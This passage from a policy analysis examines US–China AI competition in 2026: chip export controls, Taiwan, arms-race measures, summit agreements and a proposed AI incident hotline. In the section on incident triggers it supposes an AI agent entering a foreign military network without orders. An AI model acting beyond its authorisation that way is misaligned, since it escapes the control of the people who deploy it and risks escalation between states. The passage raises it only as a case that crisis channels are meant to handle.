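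Chinese leaders are less explicit. Rendall and colleagues see no obvious public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They note that the United States does not seem to be racing consistently either, since it has loosened some chip controls. CNAS says AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the central goal that it is in Silicon Valley. China could be hiding a larger effort, but these assessments are consistent with a competition that has not yet become an all-out race to AGI.

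Most talk of sabotage comes from researchers. CNAS recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI, and advises the US government to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. These recommendations are not government policy, but they show that preventive action is a respectable subject in Washington. An official threat to disable a rival's training run would be far more serious, and a mutual pledge not to disable training runs would be mildly reassuring.

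### The 2026 calls to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the call.

The companies had commercial reasons to keep going, which makes their appeal more credible than a routine statement about safety. But a large company may also welcome rules that burden its smaller competitors, and no signatory had to stop unless others did. The appeal is better evidence that the people closest to the technology expected rapid progress than that the race was about to slow.

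President Trump played down the September appeal. Rendall and colleagues observe that his administration, like other critics of AI regulation, cites the risk of losing ground to competitors. Rejecting a safety measure because of a rival nearly meets the working definition of racing, so this is one of the stronger signs. The evidence is still incomplete, since an administration that dislikes regulation might have refused anyway and mentioned China because the argument is popular.

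In November Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let companies shape the rules for their own benefit.

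A wait of 60 to 90 days might fit within the current American lead, but repeated waits could use it up. Washington could test China's intentions by offering to adopt the wait if Beijing imposed a similar one that both sides could verify. If China accepted, the United States would have less reason to fear being overtaken, and that fear would no longer explain a refusal by American officials to wait.

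## Spending, chips and trade

AI could change the balance between rival states through their economies as well as their armed forces. One country might grow much faster than another, or lose access to chips it cannot make itself. A government that expects to fall behind or lose access to chips has a reason to race, and in extreme cases to attack early. But trade also gives both sides more to lose from a war, and most trade disputes have nothing to do with preparing for one.

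### Unequal growth

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argues that AI may add more to national power through the civilian economy than through weapons. He cites the industrial revolution as a precedent. In 1790 China produced roughly a third of the world's manufactured goods and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe's share had risen to 62% and China's had fallen to 6%. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land.

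The same could happen if AI raised productivity much more in one country than in another. The faster-growing country could afford larger forces, which would lower the value its rival put on continued peace (P).

The urgency depends on the difference in growth rates. If two economies start out equal and grow at 3% and 6% a year, the faster one takes 24 years to become twice as large as the other. If AI raised the faster economy's growth to 20%, doing so would take less than five years. In the commitment model, a decline spread over decades leaves plenty of room for a settlement, so ordinary gains in productivity are unlikely to cause a preventive war, though explosive growth might.

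Being first may also matter less than it seems. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that the benefits of advanced AI will build up over years and that accidents and disruption will reduce them. Suppose the leader gains 10 units of benefit a year but loses 6 to such incidents, while a more careful follower starts three years later, gains 8 and loses 2. The follower's total overtakes the leader's after nine years. A government that believed this would have a good reason to wait, provided the leader could not use those nine years to dominate it.

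Growth statistics are a slow signal of strategic instability from AI. Agencies revise them for years, and a boom in data centre construction raises output before AI makes anyone more productive.

### Dependence on a rival's supplies

In the summer of 1941 the United States froze Japanese assets and stopped selling Japan oil. Japan had bought most of its oil from America, and its navy could estimate how many months its reserves would last. Japan attacked in December. Its leaders had wanted an empire in Asia before the embargo, but the embargo limited how long they could wait to act before the oil ran out.

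Cutting off trade can be dangerous because it can lower the threshold for striking first. In the earlier example, P = 0, F = −60 and S = −100. If 15 of the 60 lost by starting a war is lost trade, and the rival ends that trade in peacetime, P falls to −15 while F stays at −60. The threshold then drops from 0.6 to about 0.53, because the state has less left to lose by starting a war. The threat of an embargo can therefore restrain a state, but imposing the embargo removes that restraint.

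A chip embargo is less urgent than an oil embargo, because the chips a buyer already has keep working and it mainly loses future growth in computing power. AI models fall between the two, because a company that rents a model over the internet can lose it overnight, whereas one that has downloaded the weights can keep using them. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most powerful models. The government later lifted the restrictions, but foreign customers had seen how quickly they could lose access.

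The opposing view is that interdependence keeps the peace because each side can hurt the other. A recent dispute offers some support. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Both had backed down within about three weeks. However, heavy trade between Britain and Germany did not prevent them from going to war in 1914.

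The political scientist Dale Copeland reconciles these cases by looking at what governments expect. A state that depends on trade and expects it to continue has a strong reason for peace, while one that expects its rival to cut it off may feel pressure to act first. This seems to apply to AI chips too, so a stable, moderate restriction could be less dangerous than a looser policy that changes every few months.

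### Is there an AI arms race?

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race as simultaneous, abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states, caused by their competition rather than by domestic factors. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4–5% a year after inflation, and arms-race growth at above 10%, sometimes as high as 20–25%.

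Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the other conditions, but finds that military AI does not meet the spending condition. In fiscal year 2020 the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, or 0.7% of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI's share at roughly 1% and called the contest an "adoption competition", won by the organisation that uses the technology best.

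This is a fair objection to loose talk of an arms race, but Wallace's test could hardly detect a race in AI alone. If AI is 1% of a military budget and everything else grows by 4.5%, AI spending would have to reach about six and a half times its previous level in a single year to push total growth to 10%. The growth of AI spending itself is a more sensible measure. The Pentagon's request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. Compared with the $5 billion in 2020, that implies growth of about 18% a year before inflation, although the two figures cover different things and spending on new technologies often grows quickly from a small base.

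The total American military budget request for 2026 was about $1 trillion, roughly 13% more than the year before, and in January 2026 Trump called for $1.5 trillion in 2027. China's official military budget grew by 7.2% in 2025. American spending may therefore pass Wallace's threshold, while official Chinese spending does not. Ships and missile defence account for more of the American increase than AI does.

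*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) says, contrary to Scharre, that arms-race dynamics are already observable. It cites AI weapons tested in smaller wars and an exchange of military knowledge among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. This is good evidence that armed forces are competing and learning, but it doesn't show abnormal spending. The two views are compatible because they rely on different definitions of an arms race.

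Scharre also worries that armies may skip tests if they believe they are in a race, which would count as racing under the working definition. But armies can also skip tests when they have no rival. During the development of the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft, managers under schedule pressure ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline.

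### Arms races and war

Wallace also tested whether arms races lead to war. Of the 99 serious disputes involving major powers that he examined, 23 of the 28 that followed an arms race became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71. An arms race therefore preceded 88% of the wars and only 7% of the disputes that ended without one, a likelihood ratio of about 13.

Critics objected that he had in effect counted the two world wars many times, once for each pair of states. Paul Diehl used a different measure of military build-up and combined many of these cases. He found that 3 of the 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, compared with 10 of the other 74. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.9, which is uncertain because the data include only 13 wars.

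Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl (2011) later found that some of the apparent effect of arms races on war comes from existing rivalry, because long-standing rivals are more likely both to race and to fight. Analysts already know that the United States and China are rivals, so discovering a race between them should raise the estimated risk of war by less than Wallace's figures suggest.

Rivals have also sometimes settled the dispute behind an arms build-up. In *Arms Races and the Decision to Go to War*, the historian Hew Strachan describes how Britain and France resolved their colonial disputes before the First World War, after which British attention shifted to Germany. He suggests that the Anglo-French naval competition may have been a manifestation of those disputes. In Fearon's formal model of arming, a race between unequal states can end in war or peace, perhaps with some tendency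 to become more dangerous as it goes on.

Some scholars have given up on the term "arms race". War on the Rocks recounts that the strategist Colin Gray looked back on 25 years of research, including his own well-known definition, and concluded that nobody could define the term usefully. For AI, it is probably better to ask what each government is buying and why.

### Military budgets and data centres

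Private investment in data centres is far larger than military spending on AI. In February 2026, Amazon alone forecast about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it for AI. That total is roughly 15 times the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for autonomy.

Military spending is more directly relevant to the temptation to strike first, because it pays for the sensors, drones and targeting systems that threaten a rival's forces. The total matters less than what the money buys. The $13.4 billion is small by Pentagon standards, but a successful system for tracking missile launchers might cost only a fraction of it.

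Data-centre investment matters mainly because it can raise fears of a decisive lead. Chinese officials could reasonably worry about a rival with several times as much computing power, whether companies or the government own it. But the investment is a weak signal of the government's intent unless the government begins to direct the building or reserves a large share of the computing power for defence.

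### Taiwan

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's leading AI chips, including Nvidia's, and most of its advanced plants are in Taiwan, which Beijing claims. The American chip industry's trade association and Boston Consulting Group estimated in 2024 that Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity for chips below 10 nanometres in 2022 and South Korea had the rest. They forecast that Taiwan's share would fall to 47% by 2032 and that the American share would rise from almost nothing to 28%. TSMC has been making advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024.

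Dependence on Taiwan's chips could deter a Chinese attack on the island or encourage one. The table assumes that a war would stop all chip-making there, and gives Chinese and American losses in invented units of computing power. The last column divides China's loss by the American loss. The effect on chips would give China a reason to attack if it were willing to lose more than this many units itself to make the United States lose one.

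| Situation | China's loss | US loss | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan supplies both countries freely | 40 | 80 | 0.50 |
| Export controls cut off most of China's supply | 5 | 80 | 0.06 |
| The controls stay, and half of US supply moves elsewhere | 5 | 40 | 0.13 |

In the first case, China and the United States both lose heavily, so the plants help deter an attack on Taiwan. Export controls weaken this deterrent because China then has less to lose and could hurt American AI by disrupting the island. Moving production to Arizona makes such an attack less rewarding, but it also halves what the United States would lose, which weakens one American reason to defend Taiwan.

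These numbers cover only chips. *If China Attacks Taiwan* (Glaser, Wright and colleagues, 2025) also considers the damage an attack could do to China's wider economy, armed forces, social stability and international position. Those costs could easily outweigh anything China gained by setting back American AI. But *Economic Deterrence in a China Contingency* (Shatz, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) concludes that sanctions alone are unlikely to deter China and should accompany diplomacy and a convincing military response.

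Chip dependence could also give the United States a reason to attack. A *Foreign Affairs* essay reposted by Ozardiplo (2026) describes a scenario in which China gains control over Taiwan through coercion short of war. The United States still receives chips but cannot trust that it always will. It could destroy or disable TSMC's plants to keep China from using them, but doing so would cause a financial panic. Under the working definition, this would be an early attack on a rival's future AI capability, even though the plants are in Taiwan.

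Moving chip production out of Taiwan could hasten or delay Chinese action against the island. If Beijing values Taiwan's chips as leverage, it might want to act before that leverage shrinks. If it mainly wants the island without a war against America, it has a reason to wait until Washington cares less about Taiwan. Beijing claimed Taiwan decades before TSMC existed, so the second motive is probably stronger. Chips seem more likely to affect when and how China puts pressure on Taiwan than whether it wants the island.

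Analysts disagree about how close a Chinese attack on Taiwan is. Gregory Moore, in *Xi Jinping's Taiwan Dashboard*, judges that 11 of 13 indicators favour action in the near term. But several of these indicators, such as China's economic and demographic pressures, could share a cause, and the count doesn't show how many would have favoured action in quieter years. Heath (2022), writing after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, saw little sign that China was preparing to invade.

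### Protectionism or preparation for war

Gerard DiPippo warns in CSIS's *Economic Indicators of Chinese Military Action against Taiwan* that people's existing beliefs about China's plans shape how they read new events. One remedy is to decide beforehand which economic measures would make little sense in peacetime. Drawing on his work, the Carnegie Endowment (2022) lists stronger controls on moving money across the border, a freeze on foreign financial assets in China, the rapid sale and repatriation of Chinese assets abroad, and a surge in stockpiling. These steps would go well beyond China's normal policy of self-sufficiency and would be expensive if no war came.

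The same reasoning gives a test for each of the AI-related signals.

| Signal | Fits ordinary economic or security policy | Would suggest preparation for conflict |
|---|---|---|
| US chip rules | Officials grant licences or trade them for concessions | A complete cut-off that the government refuses to negotiate over |
| Chinese controls on AI technology | Licences are available and open publication continues | Laboratories stop publishing, and the state assigns their models to the armed forces |
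| Mineral restrictions | Civilian buyers get licences after a delay | Exports to likely opponents stop while state reserves grow |
| Accusations of copying | Lawsuits and sanctions against named firms | A government cites copying to justify sabotage |
| Bans on Chinese models | Limits on government use | Emergency removal from power grids, ports and military suppliers |
| Chip stockpiling and smuggling | Companies buy early and put the chips to work | The state stores chips unused or gives them to the armed forces |
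| Chip-making outside Taiwan | New plants open over several years | A sudden evacuation of engineers and equipment |

### US chip rules in 2026

American policy on selling AI chips to China reversed more than once:

- The United States had restricted advanced chips since 2022. On 15 January 2026 it moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200. Sellers had to certify that there was enough supply at home and pass independent testing in the United States, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*.
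- On 31 May officials confirmed that the licence requirement also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that the repeal of an earlier rule had left this unclear.
- By late August Nvidia had shipped its first H200s to China, though it still forecast no data-centre revenue there, as Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, reported. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October.
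- On 16 November the Commerce Department announced tighter rules on overseas data centres. They took effect three days later.
- On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that the company did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

The easing of chip export controls looks commercially motivated. The government collected a 25% tariff on the H200 sales, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the export-control bureau pressed his staff to approve sales faster. A government that expected war soon would be unlikely to ease controls in this way.

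The November rule is harder to explain by commercial motives. Its stated aim is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that chips will be diverted to other countries. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the rule treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, so Chinese companies need a licence to rent large amounts of restricted computing power abroad. The research firm SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business by early December.

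Protectionism normally helps domestic companies, but this rule costs them sales, which makes it a costly signal that Washington wants to slow Chinese AI. Officials may want this because they fear hacking or bioweapons as well as a rival's rise, so the rule is moderate evidence of racing and weak evidence of preparation for war. Its effect on Beijing could be worse than Washington intends, because Washington eased its controls and then tightened them within a year, leaving Chinese planners little reason to count on American chips.

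### Smuggling and stockpiles

SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, that would be around a million chips. The American lead in computing power may therefore be smaller than official sales figures imply. Megaspeed, a company under scrutiny, reportedly made $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have ended up in China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of a related investigation in Singapore.

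Smuggling on this scale shows strong demand, but ordinary profit can explain it. Stockpiling also has innocent causes, especially around a deadline. Shipments already on their way on 19 November could be completed until 21 December, so a rush of deliveries in those weeks would mean little. Chips that sat unused for months would be more worrying, because chips lose value quickly and a commercial buyer would therefore want to run them.

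### China's controls on AI technology and minerals

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict the other 26. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article by Rong Zhihui in a Chinese magazine, the core technology of a large model would need a licence if the model met any one of several conditions, including at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, at least two trillion parameters (the learned numbers inside the model), or a place among the world's ten most capable models.

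Technology that is already public would be exempt, including the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, despite their size. The controls would still cover ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than two trillion parameters. The draft mainly restricts sales of technology, transfers of company control to foreigners, and the installation of unpublished models abroad. It does not cover access over the internet, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports.

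China's commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it is not aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Rong links it more specifically to Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. A government that wanted to stop similar deals would write much the same rules even if it did not expect a war. The open-source exemption also makes the draft weak evidence of conflict, because a state that regarded its best models as weapons would not let companies publish them.

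China's draft export controls on AI technology could still worsen its relations with the United States. The trade expert Wendy Cutler warns in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) that the draft shows how fragile the trade truce is and that Washington may soon retaliate.

Minerals give China more immediate leverage than AI models do. It introduced export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025 and much wider controls that October. As part of the truce with Trump, it suspended the wider controls until 10 November 2026 but kept the April licences. This looks like bargaining, since China kept controls it could tighten again. The first thing to check is what happened when the suspension expired, and the second is whether civilian factories were still getting their licences.

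### Model copying and bans on Chinese AI

American companies have long accused Chinese rivals of "distilling" their models, or training new models on the answers of existing ones. In October 2026 Washington barred DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, from government agencies (Gonzalez, 2026, *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies*). *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) also describes a ban on DeepSeek in civilian agencies, while *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (Xinhua, 2026) refers more broadly to products from "Chinese companies".

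Governments often avoid a rival's software for fear of spying, so a ban on Chinese models that covers only public offices is a weak signal of instability. Extending it to private companies that use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, would be a larger step. That would also protect American developers from cheap competition, so how to interpret it would still depend on the government's reason. Removing the models would leave the United States with less to lose from a break with China, although China cannot switch off copies that Americans have already downloaded.

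That same month the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. According to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026), an Associated Press report, a jury had convicted him in January of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. The judge later dismissed the espionage charges, which require an intent to benefit a foreign government, and sentenced him to 12 months in prison. The case is therefore better evidence of theft for profit than of a Chinese state campaign. In its response, Beijing urged Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue. A government preparing to break off relations would have had little reason to do that.

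## Agreements, talks and crisis channels

The AI dialogue that Beijing urged Washington to use grew out of the 2026 summits. Talks like these can make an early attack less likely, mainly by letting a government ask what its rival is doing before assuming the worst. They are also easy to overrate, because governments announce more than they carry out.

### A scale for diplomatic signals

A diplomatic signal is better evidence of restraint if a government secretly preparing to race or attack would find it hard to produce. The scale below ranks kinds of signal from weakest to strongest.

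| Grade | Signal | What raises its value | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A statement of shared aims | Both governments publish the same specific wording | Each publishes its own version |
| 2 | A scheduled dialogue | Officials meet, bring military and technical staff, and set another date | The date passes without a meeting |
| 3 | A staffed channel with agreed triggers | Operators test it often and can answer quickly | Calls go unanswered |
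| 4 | A notification that one side actually sends | It comes early and contains details the other side can check | It comes after the press has reported the incident |
| 5 | A verified limit | Inspections continue through political quarrels | One side suspends inspections |

A promise to set up a hotline is only a statement until somebody is there to answer it.

The grades measure how much a signal reveals, not how much good it does. A strictly verified limit on something neither side wants would do little for stability, while a single message could stop a war. Governments can also skip steps, as China did in September 2024 when it told the United States in advance about a long-range missile test over the Pacific, although no treaty required it to.

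### From Beijing to Washington

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, six months after the two governments agreed they were needed. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest.

The second Trump administration had no such talks until 2026. At the Beijing summit in May, Trump and Xi agreed to start them, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Their agreement was a grade 1 signal, and specialists disagreed about its value. According to a commentary from Fudan University (2026), the summit helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. But DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert views from Stanford, refers to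 the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology policy, expected the first meeting to settle little more than basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model.

It was unclear beforehand whether that meeting would happen. GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks* reports that two sources expected it in mid-September, while a White House official denied that any AI meeting was planned for then. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue during the latest round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This completed meeting raised the record to grade 2.

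The AI dialogue benefits from being held inside the trade talks because the negotiators already meet regularly and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, has the president's attention. But a quarrel over tariffs could end the dialogue too, and the officials who would manage a military crisis work outside the trade talks.

### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House then published its summary, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both, one after the other.

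| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | AI |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |

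"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. The Chinese text, however, keeps the ordinary term for AI. The difference is probably harmless, but it could later give an official an excuse not to report an error like the one in the spring, when a chatbot misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo. That chatbot was nowhere near superintelligent in the usual sense, so the official could claim that the channel did not cover such errors.

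The difference between "by" and "in" November is smaller. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese.

The two countries agreed to have a channel, but neither passage obliges either government to use it or to report anything. The Chinese summary also includes a promise by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but sets no deadline. The memorandum may matter more for crisis stability than the AI channel, because it involves the people who would face each other at sea.

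ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a summit without major breakthroughs. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working-level and military contacts as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. That description is still fair now that the summaries have been published, because two parallel summaries are not a signed text.

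### Did the November round take place?

*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech in New York on 10 November, said he expected the two sides to use the next exchange to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary listed neither topic. By 17 November the governments had not announced a separate date.

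Trump and Xi met on 19 November at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told an interviewer that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On its face, this goes well beyond the 2024 Lima promise, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

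China's account is less specific. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. He may have meant military decisions, but Xinhua does not mention them. Bessent's version does not define a major action, so it is unclear whether the term covers an AI agent that disables a port's computers or a drone boat that rams a patrol ship. Until Beijing publishes similar wording, the Shenzhen understanding belongs near the bottom of grade 1. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement, but neither Bessent nor Xinhua confirmed it.

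It is unclear whether the promised November session of the dialogue took place. Xinhua's account of Shenzhen includes neither a session nor the incident channel, and no English-language report of a separate meeting seems to have appeared by early December. The governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Officials may also have met quietly, and the White House's denial before the September talks is a reason not to treat the lack of reports as strong evidence that they didn't. If there was no meeting at all, both governments missed a deadline they had set two months earlier.

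Either way, the exchange produced no public rules for the incident channel. In Shenzhen, the leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for their "relationship of strategic stability", which could include such rules. They are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. But *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) found the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved despite the friendly tone.

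### What the incident channel still lacks

The governments have not said publicly which incidents would trigger a message, who would receive it, how soon they would have to reply, or what either side should do next. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria, a government could still mistake a technical fault for an attack.

Lonergan treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less opaque to each other and so lowers the risk that an accident or misunderstanding will escalate. She argues that it would be a mistake to judge it as arms control, because it does not restrain either country's AI development, change the balance of AI power between them, or include verification or enforcement. By this standard, the lack of enforcement is not a failure, but the lack of detail is a problem, because a channel can only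 prevent a misunderstanding if somebody knows when to use it.

She looks to the Cold War for guidance, but warns that today's politics and the nature of AI bring new difficulties. American and Soviet leaders learned the value of a fast link during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when messages between them took hours to arrive. They opened a direct teletype line the following year, and its operators tested it every hour. In June 1967, during the Arab-Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying towards the ship to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

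The two countries added agreed triggers later. Under a 1971 agreement, each had to notify the other at once about:

- an accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon
- unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, if they could create a risk of nuclear war
- signs of interference with those warning systems, under the same condition.

This is probably the best model for AI, because it covers events whose cause the sender may not yet know. A similar list could include an AI agent that has entered a foreign military network without orders, or an AI fault that has disabled part of a warning system. In 1988 Washington and Moscow also agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, through centres staffed around the clock.

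A message also has to reach the right people. Norway told Russia in advance about a scientific rocket launched in January 1995, but the notice never reached the radar operators. They reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin's aides activated the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear response.

These precedents come from a relationship in which both governments wanted to answer, and China's record is worse. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused American calls after a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". With such delays, a hotline for AI incidents would be of little use during a cyberattack that spreads within minutes. One remedy would be to let duty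 officers send a short holding message without seeking approval, such as "we did not order this and are investigating", though it is doubtful that Beijing would allow even that.

### The safeguards that experts proposed

Two weeks before the September summit, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published much more specific proposals. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019, and whose work helps to inform the official talks. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) summarises the proposals:

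- Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and control or its strategically important infrastructure.
- Jiang wants explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, along with protection for energy, finance and healthcare.
- He also proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of automation.
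- His last proposal is a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents.

Jiang is thinking of automated systems that provoke each other in cyberspace. A government could use the hotline to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The hotline would connect the armed forces, but nobody has said who would answer the channel that Trump and Xi agreed on.

Sisson's rule would allow a government to attack its rival's nuclear command, as long as a person gave the order. Such an order would be at least as dangerous as a machine's mistake. The victim would also struggle to tell whether a person or a machine had started the attack, and therefore whether the rule had been broken. The rule would still be useful inside each government, because lawyers and commanders would have to build a human decision into their procedures.

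Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, although some of their officials have taken positions close to parts of them. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June that military AI could affect strategic stability and that weapons should stay under human control. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, which also covers nuclear weapons and missiles, while the United States divides the subject among several agencies. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who calls the AI dialogue "integral" to strategic stability but prefers the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI worldwide. If both governments endorsed even one of the red lines in the same words, that would be a stronger signal than any that the three summits produced.

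### The end of New START

New START, the most developed example of a verified limit, expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it, while the United States and China were starting to talk about AI. The treaty capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. By early 2023 the two countries had carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged over 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of their forces.

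The treaty had fallen down the scale well before then. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation over the war in Ukraine but promised to respect the numerical limits. From then on the United States could check that promise only from a distance. An analyst who recorded the treaty only as "in force" until 2026 would have missed most of the decline.

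Since the treaty expired, each side knows less about the other's forces and can add warheads to its missiles without breaking a treaty. Both therefore have more reason to assume the worst about a new AI tracking system or missile defence. But AI did not cause the treaty to collapse, and China never belonged to it, so the expiry is evidence of worse strategic conditions generally and only indirectly of instability from AI.

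The review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which nearly every country has joined, ended in May 2026 without an agreed final document. This is a weaker signal than it sounds, because the conference works by consensus and a few objectors can block a text that almost everyone supports. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 failed in the same way. A final document would have been only a statement, and the treaty itself, with its international inspections of civilian nuclear plants, is still in force.

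### The verification dilemma

Verification means checking that a rival is keeping an agreement. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), explain why this is hard for technologies with both civilian and military uses. An inspection close enough to detect cheating can also expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. If the only inspections that would work are too revealing to accept, no agreement is possible, even if both governments would keep it.

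They argue that the severity of the problem depends on how easily an inspector can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Integration matters because it determines how much else an inspector might see.

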